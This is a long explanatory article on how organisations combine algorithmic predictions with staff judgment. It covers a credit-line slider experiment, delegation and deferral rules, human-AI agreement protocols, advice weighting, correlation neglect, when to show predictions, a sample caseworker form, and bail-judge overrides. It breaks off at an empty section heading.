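The researchers randomly gave about half of 428 lenders a slider. It started at the model's recommended credit line, and lenders could drag it towards "conservative" or "aggressive". An email told them to move it if they had information of their own about a customer. Moving the slider changed the credit report, so lenders could depart from the model and still satisfy their employers' approval process. The slider went live on 30 November 2018, and the data cover close to 500,000 borrowers from October 2018 to February 2019. Neither group of lenders knew they were in an experiment.

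Credit2B's system did not save the slider's movements, so the researchers had to infer its use from the gap between the amount lent and the model's recommendation. Before the launch, this gap averaged about 51% of the recommended line in both groups. Afterwards it grew by about 18 percentage points more among lenders with the slider. In the strictest comparison, between loans from different lenders to the same borrower in the same month, the difference was 13 points.

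The slider had no detectable effect on total lending. Lenders used it to move credit between borrowers, making many small cuts and a smaller number of large increases, and shifted some lending from the safest borrowers to those with lower scores.

Some of the lenders' departures from the model seem to reflect private information. Of the loans far from the recommendation, 18% had a written comment about the borrower on file, compared with 6% of the others. One comment was about a rumour that the borrower had lost its largest customer. Lenders with the slider also departed more from the model for private firms that had no social media accounts. The model presumably had less data about these firms.

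The table shows the difference in loan performance over the next two months between lenders with the slider and lenders without it. Experian is a separate credit-scoring company whose scores do not use Credit2B's lending data.

| Borrowers | Share of lending that became overdue | Experian score (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 13 points lower | 2.8 higher |
| Private firms without social media | 18 points lower | 3.9 higher |
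| Private firms with social media | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Publicly traded firms | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Firms with many competing lenders | 25 points higher (borderline) | No clear difference |

The researchers grouped borrowers by how much public information existed about them, and only those with very little showed clear gains on both measures. For private firms with a Facebook, Twitter or LinkedIn account, the model alone did about as well as the model plus the lender's discretion.

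Where lenders competed for a borrower, credit risk got worse. Besides the borderline rise in late payment, loans were slightly more likely to end up with a collection agency, and Credit2B's own score fell by 1.2 points relative to the control group. (That score is weaker evidence than Experian's, because changes in lending may feed into it.)

These lenders may have taken on the extra risk deliberately. Their sales orders grew much faster than the control group's. The researchers put the difference at 68%, but their estimate is 0.68 in logarithms, which means that orders nearly doubled relative to the control group, with a wide margin of error. The order data are totals for each lender, so they can't show whether the extra orders came from the contested borrowers. If they did, the lenders were using the slider to pursue sales, while the model's score was about paying on time.

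The experiment is good evidence that a simple control can change lending and improve it on average. The evidence on who benefits is weaker because the researchers did not register the subgroups in advance. They did base them on earlier theory, though, and a machine-learning search for the borrowers on whom lenders used the most discretion picked out similar groups. Two months is also a short time to judge credit risk, and Costello sat on Credit2B's advisory board. The missing slider records limit the research. They would also have kept Credit2B from moving to a design that corrects for bias, because it could not work out which lenders' adjustments were too generous.

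### When to hand over the decision

A lender who wants more sales and an employer who wants fewer bad debts can make different decisions from the same information. Xu (2024) analyses this problem in *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions*. In the paper, an organisation sees a prediction and then either acts on it or hands the decision to a member of staff, who has private information but may weigh false positives and false negatives differently from the organisation.

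Suppose that, for the benefits office, stopping a proper claim does 3 units of harm and paying an improper one does 2. If $p$ is the probability that a claim is improper, stopping it does $3(1-p)$ units of harm on average and paying it does $2p$, so the office should stop payments only when $p$ is above 0.6. The caseworker's manager complains loudly about overpayments, so the caseworker stops payments when $p$ is above 0.4. When $p$ is between 0.4 and 0.6, the caseworker stops payments that the office should make.

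The table compares average costs, measured by the office's own standard. The second column shows the probability after accounting for the caseworker's private information.

| Model's probability | Probability after the caseworker's information | Cost if the system decides | Cost if the caseworker decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 or 0.8, equally often | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | Still 0.3 (no private information) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
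| 0.3 | 0.15 or 0.45, equally often | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 two times in three, otherwise 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.43 |

In the first row, handing the decision to the caseworker halves the cost. The caseworker pays the claims at 0.2 and stops those at 0.8, and the office would have done the same if it had known what the caseworker knew. Xu proves that, in general, handing over is strictly better only if the private information can lead to either decision and the organisation would agree with both.

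The third row fails the condition. When the caseworker's information raises the probability to 0.45, the caseworker stops a payment that the office would have made. A caseworker with no private information would have paid every claim scored 0.3, so in this case a little private information makes the decisions worse. With better information, as in the last row, the office again does better by handing the decision to the caseworker.

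This is why always keeping a human in the loop can harm some people. If 200 claimants are in the third row's position, an automatic system would pay them all. A caseworker would stop 100 of the payments, and 55 of those 100 people would be entitled to the money. Xu proves that some predictions of this kind exist whenever the two cut-offs differ and the private information is imperfect. The theorem does not establish how many cases they cover. Requiring a person to decide every claim could still lower the office's total costs, because of the gains on claims like those in the first row.

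If the office sees each prediction before choosing whether the system or a caseworker decides, a better-informed caseworker never leaves the office worse off, because it can always fall back on the automatic decision. Child protection services in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, divide cases in roughly this way. According to Xu, the system automatically selects a report of maltreatment for investigation if its risk score is high enough, and a social worker decides about the rest.

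The theory assumes that the organisation knows the caseworker's cut-off and the quality of their information, and that the caseworker combines probabilities without error. Xu acknowledges that bias is hard to separate from private information in real data. A caseworker who stops many low-scored claims may be too strict or may know something the model does not, and a list of overrides looks the same either way.

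### Learning which cases to refer

*Learning to defer* avoids some of this difficulty by using results instead of motives. The organisation trains a second model, which decides whether the first model or a person should handle each case. Let $m(x)$ be the expected cost of the model's decision on cases with recorded data $x$, $h(x)$ the expected cost of the person's decision on the same cases, and $c$ the cost of the person's time. The rule is to refer a case when

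$$h(x) + c < m(x).$$

In the invented office, suppose that 60 of the month's 150 flags come from a one-month jump in income. Of these 60 claims, 45 are proper, and caseworkers would decide 12 of the 60 wrongly. Of the other 90 flagged claims, 35 are proper and caseworkers would decide 40 wrongly. Stopping every flagged payment makes 80 errors, and sending every flagged claim to a caseworker makes 52. Sending only the income jumps to caseworkers and stopping the rest makes 47, with 60 reviews instead of 150. (These figures count both kinds of error equally and ignore the cost of staff time.)

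The rule of consulting emergency doctors about only one group of patients is a simple form of deferral. A deferral rule can also adjust for a caseworker who is too strict, even if nobody has measured the caseworker's cut-off. If past decisions on claims scored 0.3 were poor by the office's own standard, $h(x)$ is high and the system stops referring such claims to the caseworker.

With enough data, the best referral rule does at least as well as the model alone or the staff alone, because the possible rules include referring no cases and referring every case. This guarantee holds only if future cases resemble the training data and staff keep deciding as they did before. Staff may decide differently if the new system leaves them only hard cases. Training also requires past human decisions with known outcomes, which are often unavailable because of selective labels.

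A more basic weakness is that the rule uses only recorded data. Those data can show that caseworkers do well on income jumps, but not that a particular claimant has a letter about back pay. If the woman's employer had paid the 800 euros in four instalments, her record would show no sudden jump, and the system might never refer her to a caseworker, so she would need a way to ask for one herself.

### Exchanging views over several rounds

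Deferral assigns each case to either the model or a person. In a multi-round protocol, both work on the same case, which could be useful when a doctor has felt a patient's abdomen and the model has been trained on thousands of scans.

*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) describes an exchange in which neither side has to explain its evidence. The model states a probability, such as the chance that a claim is improper. A person, such as a caseworker, replies with their own, and the two take turns revising until their estimates are close. Agreement is guaranteed only if both sides are *conversation-calibrated*. For the model, this means that among all the claims on which it gives 70% after the caseworker has said 40%, 70% turn out to be improper.

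If they do, each revision that closes a gap also improves accuracy. Moving from 40% to a calibrated 70% lowers the expected squared error by $0.3^2 = 0.09$. As long as the two sides are more than $\epsilon$ apart on more than a share $\delta$ of cases, every round lowers the average squared error by more than $\epsilon^2\delta$. That error starts at no more than 1 and cannot fall below zero, so on all but a share $\delta$ of cases they agree within

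$$K = \frac{1}{\epsilon^2\delta}$$

rounds. To get within 10 percentage points on 90% of claims, this allows up to 1,000 rounds. It is a worst-case limit, and real exchanges may be much shorter, but no caseworker would sit through even fifty. A version in which the two sides exchange recommended actions instead of probabilities has a limit of $1/(\epsilon\delta)$, or 100 rounds for the same settings.

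The researchers give an algorithm that makes any model conversation-calibrated, whoever it interacts with, provided that the true outcome is known after each case. No algorithm can do this for the caseworker, so an office would have to check the assumption that its caseworkers are conversation-calibrated, though this is weaker than assuming they are perfectly rational.

Agreement also doesn't guarantee that the two sides have pooled their information. Suppose a claim is improper exactly when the claimant's form and the payroll record disagree about whether the claimant worked in March. The model has only the payroll record, the caseworker has only the form, and each document is equally likely to show work or no work, whatever the other shows. Each side estimates a 50% chance that the claim is improper, so the estimates match and the exchange ends. Comparing the two documents would have shown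 for certain whether the claim was improper.

*Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives a condition under which this cannot happen. Under this *weak-learning condition*, whenever the two sides' combined information predicts better than a constant guess, at least one side's information must also do so alone, if only slightly. The payroll example fails the condition because each document is useless without the other. Linear models satisfy it, roughly because each fact in them raises or lowers the forecast by itself. For these models, the exchange ends up at least about as accurate over many cases as the best linear model trained on both sides' data, although neither side shares its data. Back pay fits this pattern poorly because it matters only for interpreting the March income, so typing "back pay" into a field would be quicker and safer than trading percentages.

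*Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) shows that agreement becomes less reliable as more parties hold pieces of the information, and that an early agreement may not last if the exchange continues. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025), which studies parties with different goals, points out that agreement protocols also assume everyone states their true beliefs. A claimant or a caseworker with a stake in the result may not do so.

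The content of the messages also matters. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) compares exchanging probabilities with exchanging only proposed actions. In one case from its theoretical example, the first party puts the probability that action is needed at 0.70. The second has contrary evidence and lowers it to 0.55. The first combines that reply with further evidence of its own, reaches 0.45 and decides against acting. If the two had exchanged only recommendations, the second would have replied "act", because 0.55 is still above one half, and the first would have learned nothing. With the weights in this example, exchanging recommendations leads to the wrong action in a quarter of cases.

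The advantage can disappear if the stated probabilities are biased. Shi and colleagues had language models solve mazes together, with each model seeing only part of the maze. The models' stated probabilities were often no better than plain recommendations, but correcting them for past bias consistently improved the results. The calculation with caseworkers' reports used the same remedy, but these experiments involved only AI systems.

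*Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) leaves the last word with the person instead of aiming for agreement. For example, a doctor lists the diagnoses that seem possible, the AI replies with its own list, and they exchange messages until the doctor decides to stop. The method limits two kinds of failure. *Counterfactual harm* occurs when the AI leaves out a right answer that the doctor had listed. A failure of *complementarity* occurs when the doctor has missed the right answer and the AI leaves it out too. The user sets a maximum rate for each failure and can define what counts as one, including whether the doctor must have listed the right answer once or in two consecutive rounds.

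The AI includes an answer if its estimated probability is high enough, with separate cut-offs for answers that the doctor has listed and answers that the doctor has not. After each case, once the truth is known, the system changes the cut-offs. With a target of 5% for harm and a step size of 0.1, one harmful omission loosens the relevant cut-off by 0.095, and each case without one tightens it by 0.005. One omission therefore balances 19 cases without one, which is a rate of 5%. For a target $\varepsilon$, step size $\eta$ and $T$ cases, the average failure rate is at most

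$$\varepsilon + \frac{1+\eta}{\eta T}.$$

This falls from 27% after 50 cases to 6.1% after 1,000. The guarantee needs no assumptions about how the person behaves, which matters because the AI's first list influences what the person proposes next. An earlier single-round version, *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), could set its cut-offs from past cases because the AI replied only at the end.

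Noorani and colleagues tested the method on 50 people over a total of 1,000 trials. Participants saw a cluttered picture for one second, guessed a range of three numbers for how many shapes of one kind it contained, and revised the range after seeing the AI's suggestions. In the version with the strictest limits, people who started with the right number in their range later dropped it in 5.1% of trials when the AI's suggestions included it, and in 35.3% when they left it out. Difficult pictures could explain part of this gap, since they would mislead both the person and the AI. More convincing evidence comes from comparing randomly assigned versions, where people using a version with a looser limit on harm gave up correct answers more often.

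The guarantee covers the AI's lists, not the person's final decision. It is also an average over all cases, including those where the person never had the right answer. If doctors start with the right diagnosis half the time, a 5% limit allows the AI to leave it out in up to 10% of the cases where they had it. The AI can also meet both limits by listing every possible answer. A list of four diagnoses out of fifty would still help a doctor, but a benefits office only decides whether a claim is proper or improper, so a list with both answers would not help.

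## Getting useful information from staff

Caseworkers with an adjustment box and lenders with a slider still have to decide how far to move the number. Experiments show that people tend to make predictable errors when they do this. Changing the information and questions on the screen can prevent some of these errors, even if staff gain no expertise.

### The same weight in every case

Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2025), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, studied people who forecast demand for products with an algorithm's help. The people also had information that the algorithm lacked. When that information matters a lot, they should move far from the algorithm's forecast, and when it hardly matters they should stay close. The researchers suspected that people do neither, and instead use *naive advice weighting*. If $H$ is the person's own forecast and $A$ is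 the algorithm's, the final forecast is

$$F = wH + (1-w)A,$$

with the same weight $w$ every time, whether or not the person knows anything valuable about the case.

An invented example shows why this goes wrong. Suppose that demand for a product follows this equation:

$$\text{demand} = 131 + 1.6 \times \text{public} + 0.75 \times \text{private}.$$

The algorithm has only the public figure. If that figure is 50, its forecast is 131 + 80 = 211, whatever the private figure is. Suppose a person sees both figures, always guesses 20 too high, and always averages their guess with the algorithm's forecast.

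| | Private figure is 100 | Private figure is 4 |
|---|---|---|
| True demand | 286 | 214 |
| Algorithm's forecast | 211 (misses by 75) | 211 (misses by 3) |
| Person's own forecast | 306 (misses by 20) | 234 (misses by 20) |
| Average of the two | 258.5 (misses by 27.5) | 222.5 (misses by 8.5) |

The person should have ignored the algorithm in the first case and their own forecast in the second. In both cases, the average of the two forecasts is worse than the better forecast. To hit the true figure, the person would need to put a weight of about 0.79 on their own forecast in the first case and 0.13 in the second. No single weight comes close in both cases. The weight with the smallest total squared error is about 0.75, which misses by 3.5 in the first case and 14 in the second.

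*Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025), a study based on a game show, notes that when two people are about equally accurate, the average of their estimates is usually the best answer, especially if their errors are independent. People tend to give advice less than equal weight. In a meta-analysis the study cites, they gave it 0.39 on average and their own view 0.61. At those weights, the forecaster in the table would miss by about 17 and 11. But the argument for averaging depends on neither side being clearly better, and private information makes the person much better in some cases and worse in others.

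In the first experiment by Balakrishnan and colleagues, online participants forecast demand for 20 products and could see the algorithm's predictions. They tended towards naive advice weighting, following the algorithm too closely when their private information was valuable and not closely enough when it wasn't. This raised their prediction error by 20% to 61%.

The benefits office should therefore be careful about how it interprets its own records. A caseworker who always moves halfway to the model's answer looks balanced, and the average size of their adjustments would not show a problem. Telling them to trust the model more would improve their decisions on ordinary claims but worsen them on the claims where the office needs their judgment.

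### Telling people what the model uses

To decide whether to depart from a model's score, a caseworker needs to know whether the model already uses the information they have. Suppose a claimant went part-time in February. If the model takes contracted hours as an input, the score already reflects the change and the caseworker should not adjust for it. If it doesn't, the score is too high or too low by however much those hours matter. Without a list of the model's inputs, the caseworker can't tell which is true, and a natural guess is to give the model about the same weight as usual.

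The second experiment by Balakrishnan and colleagues tested *feature transparency*, which means telling people which inputs the algorithm considers. This cut prediction error by 25%, even when the algorithm was otherwise a black box. Feature transparency takes an organisation much less work than explaining each prediction, because the list of inputs is the same for every case and nobody has to work out how the model combines them.

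A third experiment tested an intervention meant to stop participants averaging altogether by making them use only their private information when deciding how far to depart from the algorithm. This cut error by 34%. The two reductions come from separate experiments, so the difference of nine percentage points is only a rough guide to what trying to stop averaging altogether adds.

The demand equation has two figures, one public and one private. A real risk model may have two hundred inputs, some with names that only its developers understand, and a full list would not be very clear to somebody with ten minutes per claim. An office would probably have to group the inputs ("pay in each of the last 12 months") and also name the obvious things the model does not use, such as letters and case notes.

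### Asking for an adjustment instead of a forecast

An organisation can change the question it asks people so that they no longer do the averaging, instead of training them to stop. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, by Ibrahim, Kim and Tong, compares two questions. The usual one, the *direct forecast*, asks what the person thinks the figure will be. The other, the *private information adjustment*, asks how much the algorithm should change its forecast to account for information that the person has and the algorithm does not use. In both designs, the algorithm uses the person's answer as an input and produces the final number. The researchers prove that if people make random errors, asking for the adjustment leads to more accurate predictions.

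Asking staff for a direct forecast makes them redo work that the algorithm has already done better. To forecast a claimant's countable income, a caseworker has to work through twelve months of payroll data and then add what only they know. Any mistake with the payroll data carries into the forecast. A caseworker who reports only an adjustment to the algorithm's forecast doesn't have to handle the payroll data.

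The earlier income example can show the size of the effect. In units of 100 euros, the private factor has a variance of 25, and the caseworker's noise in judging it has a variance of 9. Suppose that digesting the payroll records adds separate noise with a variance of 16. In both designs the office removes any steady bias and gives what is left the best weight. For the direct forecast, it first subtracts the model's own figure, which leaves the private factor plus both kinds of noise. The expected losses are

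$$\text{adjustment: } \frac{25 \times 9}{25+9} \approx 6.6, \qquad \text{direct forecast: } \frac{25 \times (9+16)}{25+9+16} = 12.5.$$

Ignoring the caseworker altogether gives a loss of 25, so either question is worth asking, but the direct forecast throws away about a third of the possible improvement. More generally, let $V$ be the variance of the private factor, $a$ the variance of the noise in judging private information and $b$ the variance of the noise in handling public information. The adjustment question's advantage in this simple model is

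$$\frac{V^2\, b}{(V+a+b)(V+a)}.$$

The advantage disappears when $b$ is zero. It also fits the findings of Ibrahim and colleagues, whose models show no gap between the questions for perfectly consistent forecasters. In these models, the gap grows with people's random error in using public information and shrinks with their random error in using private information. If the caseworker's noise in judging the private factor had a variance of 100 instead of 9, the losses would be 20.0 and 20.6, so the choice of question would hardly matter.

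Asking for an adjustment can't correct a person's misjudgment of what their private information is worth. If the forecaster who always guessed 20 too high was misreading the public figure, they would answer the adjustment question with "add 75" and "add 3", and both final forecasts would be perfect. If they were overrating the private figure, they would answer "add 95" and "add 23", and the final forecasts would be 20 too high, just like the forecaster's own.

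Some evidence from outside the laboratory suggests that people can add value by changing an algorithm's inputs. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, from the journal *Management Science*, summarises a large field experiment by Kesavan and colleagues (2025) at an American chain selling car parts. Letting people adjust the forecasts that fed the chain's inventory algorithm raised profits by 4.92% on average. The gains were largest for products with high margins, products with little sales history and products from large suppliers. The result for products with little sales history is similar to that of the slider experiment, where discretion helped most with borrowers who had little public information available about them. However, the chain's experiment compared adjustments with no adjustments, so it does not show that adjustments beat direct forecasts.

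The same introduction describes a method by Flicker (2025) for managers deciding how much stock to order. Managers often notice things that automated systems miss but use them poorly when placing orders, so in Flicker's method they give only a forecast. The method corrects the forecast for bias, converts it into a range of possible demand with probabilities, and bases the order on that range. In eight experiments, some of which gave people their private information as images or sounds, the method did better than both the managers' own orders and the algorithms used for comparison. This is a reason for the benefits office to ask caseworkers what they know about a claimant's income before asking whether to stop the payment.

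### Counting the same evidence twice

An adjustment should contain only what the model has missed, but people find it hard to leave out what it has already counted. A caseworker might notice the jump in the woman's March pay, become suspicious, and then take the model's flag as confirmation. But the model flagged the claim because of the same jump, so the caseworker would be counting one piece of evidence twice.

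This mistake is called *correlation neglect*. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, work out when it makes AI advice harmful. In their model, a person and an AI each collect clues from a common pool. The *overlap* $\lambda$ is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. The person knows how reliable their own view and the AI's are, but combines the two as though they had no clues in common.

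The model measures reliability by precision, which is one divided by the variance. Let $\tau_0$ be the precision of what everybody knows before looking at the case, $\tau_H$ that of the person's clues and $\tau_A$ that of the AI's, and let $T$ be the sum of all three. The expected squared error of the person with AI advice is

$$\frac{T + 2\lambda\tau_A}{T^2}.$$

If the two sets of clues were separate, $\lambda$ would be zero and the error would be $1/T$. Any error above $1/T$ comes from the overlap.

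For example, if the caseworker has ten clues and the model has five, each with a precision of 0.1, and $\tau_0$ is 1, then the caseworker alone has an expected squared error of 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5.

| Model's clues that the caseworker already has | Caseworker alone | With the model, ignoring the overlap | With the model, allowing for the overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 0.500 | 0.464 | 0.455 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.500 | 0.528 | 0.493 |

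With two shared clues, the model helps even a caseworker who counts them twice. With four, that caseworker does worse than with no model, although the model contains a real clue that the caseworker lacks. Amin and colleagues prove that AI advice always helps a person who neglects the overlap if the overlap, $\lambda$, is below one half. Above one half, the advice helps only if the AI's precision exceeds $(\tau_0 + \tau_H)(2\lambda - 1)$, and a weaker AI does harm.

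At 80% overlap in the example, that threshold is 1.2, or more than twelve clues' worth. But a model with twelve clues is already more accurate than the caseworker is, with or without its help. So showing this caseworker the model's output is never the office's best option. The office should let the caseworker decide alone while the model is weak and let the model decide alone once it is strong.

The researchers conclude that if AI keeps improving and people don't learn to allow for overlap, automation eventually becomes the best option everywhere. This conclusion assumes that people never learn, so it shouldn't be read as a forecast. In the model, a person who allowed for the overlap correctly would gain from AI advice or, at worst, lose nothing. The researchers did not measure overlap in any real workplace.

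There is evidence that experts make the underlying mistake. Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) quotes a study by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz, which found that radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own and didn't account for the correlation between the two. The study also found that, unless these errors were corrected, it was best to assign each case either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and rarely to a radiologist with AI help.

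Amin and colleagues suggest training AI systems to predict what people miss instead of what they already know. For the benefits office, this might mean a model that detects patterns across thousands of claims and leaves the obvious jump in pay to the caseworker. Feature transparency should also help, because a caseworker who sees "March pay" on the list of inputs has a reason not to count it again.

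A list won't catch every overlap, though. The model may have no field for late wage reports but still have the employer's name, and have learned from old claims that flags at this firm are often false alarms. A caseworker who checks the list carefully and then adjusts for the firm's late reporting would count it twice. Only comparing past adjustments with outcomes would reveal this.

### When to show the prediction

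A caseworker who sees the model's score first may never form a separate view. An office can avoid this by asking for the caseworker's judgment before showing the score. In an earlier experiment on bail decisions, this order produced the most accurate human predictions. But showing everybody the score afterwards can also make some answers worse. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022) reanalysed that experiment and found that people's first predictions were at least as accurate as the algorithm's in 66% of cases and more accurate in 36%. In about a third of the cases where people had been more accurate, seeing the algorithm's prediction made their answers worse.

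Noti and Chen therefore built a system that waits for the person's prediction and then decides whether to show the algorithm's. They trained it on 6,250 predictions by 250 people, labelling each prediction by whether the algorithm or the person was closer to the truth. They then recruited 1,096 online workers, who each read descriptions of 50 defendants and estimated every defendant's chance of breaking the terms of pretrial release.

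The table compares five arrangements, and the researchers assigned people to them at random. The first score is one minus the average gap between the estimate and what happened (0 or 1). The second squares each gap before averaging, so large misses count more. A false positive here means rating a defendant as a risk when they would have kept to the terms.

| When people saw the algorithm's prediction | Score | Score with squared gaps | False positive rate | False negative rate |
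|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.560 | 0.719 | 52.6% | 36.3% |
| Always, after their own prediction | 0.578 | 0.770 | 38.0% | 41.8% |
| In randomly chosen cases | 0.578 | 0.755 | 39.4% | 43.6% |
| When the trained system expected it to help | 0.622 | 0.781 | 22.9% | 51.4% |
| Only when it really was more accurate | 0.653 | 0.825 | 19.6% | 37.5% |

Nobody could use the last arrangement in practice, because it requires knowing the outcome in advance, but it shows how much a better system could gain. The trained system chose correctly whether to show advice 74% of the time, and showed it in 37% of cases. People using it did better than those who always saw the prediction on both scores, though only narrowly on the second. They also did better than the algorithm on the first score (about 0.60) but not on the second (about 0.80).

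Most of the reduction in false positives came with more false negatives. People who got selective advice missed more than half of the defendants who went on to break the terms, while those who always saw the prediction missed 42%. The average scores don't show this trade-off. A benefits office that cares most about not stopping proper claims might accept the trade-off, but one under pressure over improper payments would not.

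People also accepted advice more often when it was rare. They accepted it about 74% of the time when the trained system chose the cases, 68% when it appeared in random cases, and 31% when it always appeared. Rarity therefore seems to explain most of the difference, and good timing only a little. An office that seldom shows advice could easily lead staff to believe bad advice without intending to.

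The experiment is weaker evidence about private information than its size suggests. The participants worked from written descriptions and never met a defendant, so they knew very little that the algorithm didn't. With real caseworkers, the trained system could do harm. A caseworker who has a letter about back pay and one who has misread the file can both give estimates far from the model's. A system that uses only the two estimates can't distinguish these cases, and may steer both caseworkers toward its advice. It is safer to ask caseworkers what relevant facts they have before showing them the score.

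### How much to show

Some organisations show a band, such as "high risk", instead of an exact score. A band is quicker to read and might stop people from worrying about the difference between 71% and 74%, but it also makes private information harder to use. Suppose the office labels every claim above 50% "probably improper", and two of these claims score 55% and 95%. For each, the caseworker has a letter of a kind that is four times as common with proper claims as with improper ones. The letter lowers the probability that the claim is improper to about 23% for the first and about 83% for the second. The caseworker should pay the first and stop the second, but cannot tell which is which because both have the same label.

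Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, looked for the best way to divide work and disclose predictions in fact-checking. The best policy automated the cases where the AI was confident and gave people the uncertain ones with the AI's full prediction, as there was little reason to withhold any of it. People gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident about their own information and less because they distrusted the AI. This suggests giving staff feedback on their own accuracy instead of promoting the model's.

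Once the AI had handled the cases it was confident about, showing people its predictions on the rest also brought negligible benefit. This may be partly because a prediction near 50% gives them little information. Amin and colleagues add that the method assumes a person's chance of being right depends only on the probability the AI's signal implies, and that this assumption usually fails when the person and the AI share evidence. The result may therefore not carry over to caseworkers who use the same payroll data as the model.

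Another option is to show people facts about the case instead of a prediction, or alongside one. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* (Guo and Spiess, 2026) studies algorithms that pick a few facts from a long file for a person to look at, and these facts can differ from case to case. For the woman with the back pay, the algorithm might pick out her March income because it is so different from her income in other months. Seeing it might remind the caseworker that her employer often reports late. A fixed summary of her age, rent and household size wouldn't remind the caseworker of this. The caseworker can also check a highlighted fact against the file, whereas a summary written by a language model might contain errors.

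The researchers tested the idea in a simulation using survey data on 1,521 homes around Minneapolis. The simulation models a reader who knows how 44 characteristics of homes usually go together, sees a few facts about one home, and estimates everything else, including its value. The error is scaled to equal 1 when the reader sees no facts about the home.

| Facts shown | Same facts for every home | Facts chosen for each home |
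|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| All 43 (everything except the value) | 0.24 | 0.24 |

In a simulation with no human participants, one well-chosen fact did about as well as ten fixed ones, and ten did better than the whole file. But the algorithm had access to each home's value, which the reader had to estimate, so it could pick facts that pushed the estimate towards that value. A benefits office doesn't know which claims are improper when it decides what to highlight, so its gains would presumably be smaller.

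Showing someone a true and relevant fact can make them less accurate. In an example adapted from the paper, a claimant may have a second job or a lodger but never both, and "neither", "job" and "lodger" are equally likely. Suppose the claimant has neither. A reader who sees nothing puts the chance of a job and the chance of a lodger at one third each, and the squared errors add up to 2/9, or about 0.22. If the system shows only "no second job", a reader who takes this at face value raises the chance of a lodger to one half, and the total squared error rises to 0.25.

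A more sophisticated reader would ask why the system showed that fact. If it always highlights a job or a lodger when there is one, then "no second job" implies there is no lodger either. Guo and Spiess recommend designing for readers who don't reason like this, because systems built for sophisticated readers are hard to compute and can badly mislead everyone else. An office could help by stating its rule on the screen, for example "these are the three entries that differ most from this claimant's usual pattern".

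### Wording an input form

The form below is for the benefits office's caseworkers. It combines ideas from separate experiments, and nobody has tested the combination. It also may not suit every caseworker. In a field experiment with pharmaceutical salespeople, AI support improved performance when the company tailored it to how they think. Without that tailoring, they could perform worse than with no AI support. The form also assumes honest answers, which an office has to check separately.

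The model here estimates how much of a claimant's March income counts against the benefit. The caseworker sees the estimate only after answering the first four items.

1. "The model used these facts: pay in each of the last 12 months, contracted hours, household size and rent. It did not use letters, case notes or phone calls. The entry that differs most from this claimant's usual pattern is March pay: 1,700 euros, against about 900 in other months."
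2. "Is any of these facts wrong, out of date or entered under the wrong month? Correct it here and attach the document that shows this."
3. "Do you know anything else that affects this claimant's March income and is not covered above? Write down the fact and how you know it. If you know nothing else, enter 0 in the next box."
4. "Because of that fact alone, by how many euros should the model's estimate go up or down? Do not give your own estimate of the total."
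5. "The model's estimate, with your corrections and adjustment, is now shown below. If you would still decide differently, say whether this is because of another fact or because of the consequences for the claimant."

If the woman has sent in a payslip, the caseworker uses the second item to move the 800 euros to the autumn and enters 0 in the fourth, because subtracting 800 there as well would remove the back pay twice. A colleague who has no payslip but knows the employer's habits would leave the second item blank, write "this firm often pays wages late" in the third, and perhaps enter minus 300 in the fourth. The office then weights that 300 according to how accurate the colleague's earlier estimates were.

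## When staff overrides reduced errors and when they added them

The last item on the form lets a caseworker override the model's estimate even after correcting and adjusting it. Researchers have studied overrides in courts, child protection, lending, retail and hiring. On average, overrides were harmful in some of these settings and helpful in others, but their effects differed greatly between people and between cases.

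### Bail judges and a risk score

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic US city between October 2016 and March 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court and of being arrested again, and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 18% of the recommendations. They detained 12% of the people the algorithm would have released, and released 54% of those it would have detained.

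By law, these judges may consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or be arrested for a new offence (together, "misconduct"). That gives a clear standard, but simply comparing misconduct rates would be unfair to lenient judges, who release riskier people. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For example, suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 14 of them commit misconduct. If releasing the 80 defendants with the lowest risk scores would have led to only 12 cases of misconduct, the judge's choices added two cases without releasing any more people.

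Nobody knows what detained defendants would have done if released, a problem called selective labels. The researchers dealt with this by using the court's rota, which assigned judges to cases more or less at random. Some judges release nearly everyone below a given score, so the behavior of those defendants indicates how the whole group behaves. Where no judge released everyone, the researchers extended the trend across judges to estimate what would have happened if everyone had been released.

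Overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% did no better than they would have by choosing overrides at random. The other 10%, about six judges, did better than the algorithm. The two groups overrode equally often and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They also had similar politics and years of experience, although far fewer of the better judges had worked in law enforcement.

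The researchers found similar results for each type of misconduct, including violent rearrests. This suggests that the weaker judges were not simply pursuing a different goal, such as preventing violence even if more people missed court. The estimates also changed little when the researchers extended the trend in other ways. This is strong evidence about these judges, but they had little chance to learn anything new about a defendant. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which generally lasted less than five minutes.

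### Hotline staff and a faulty score

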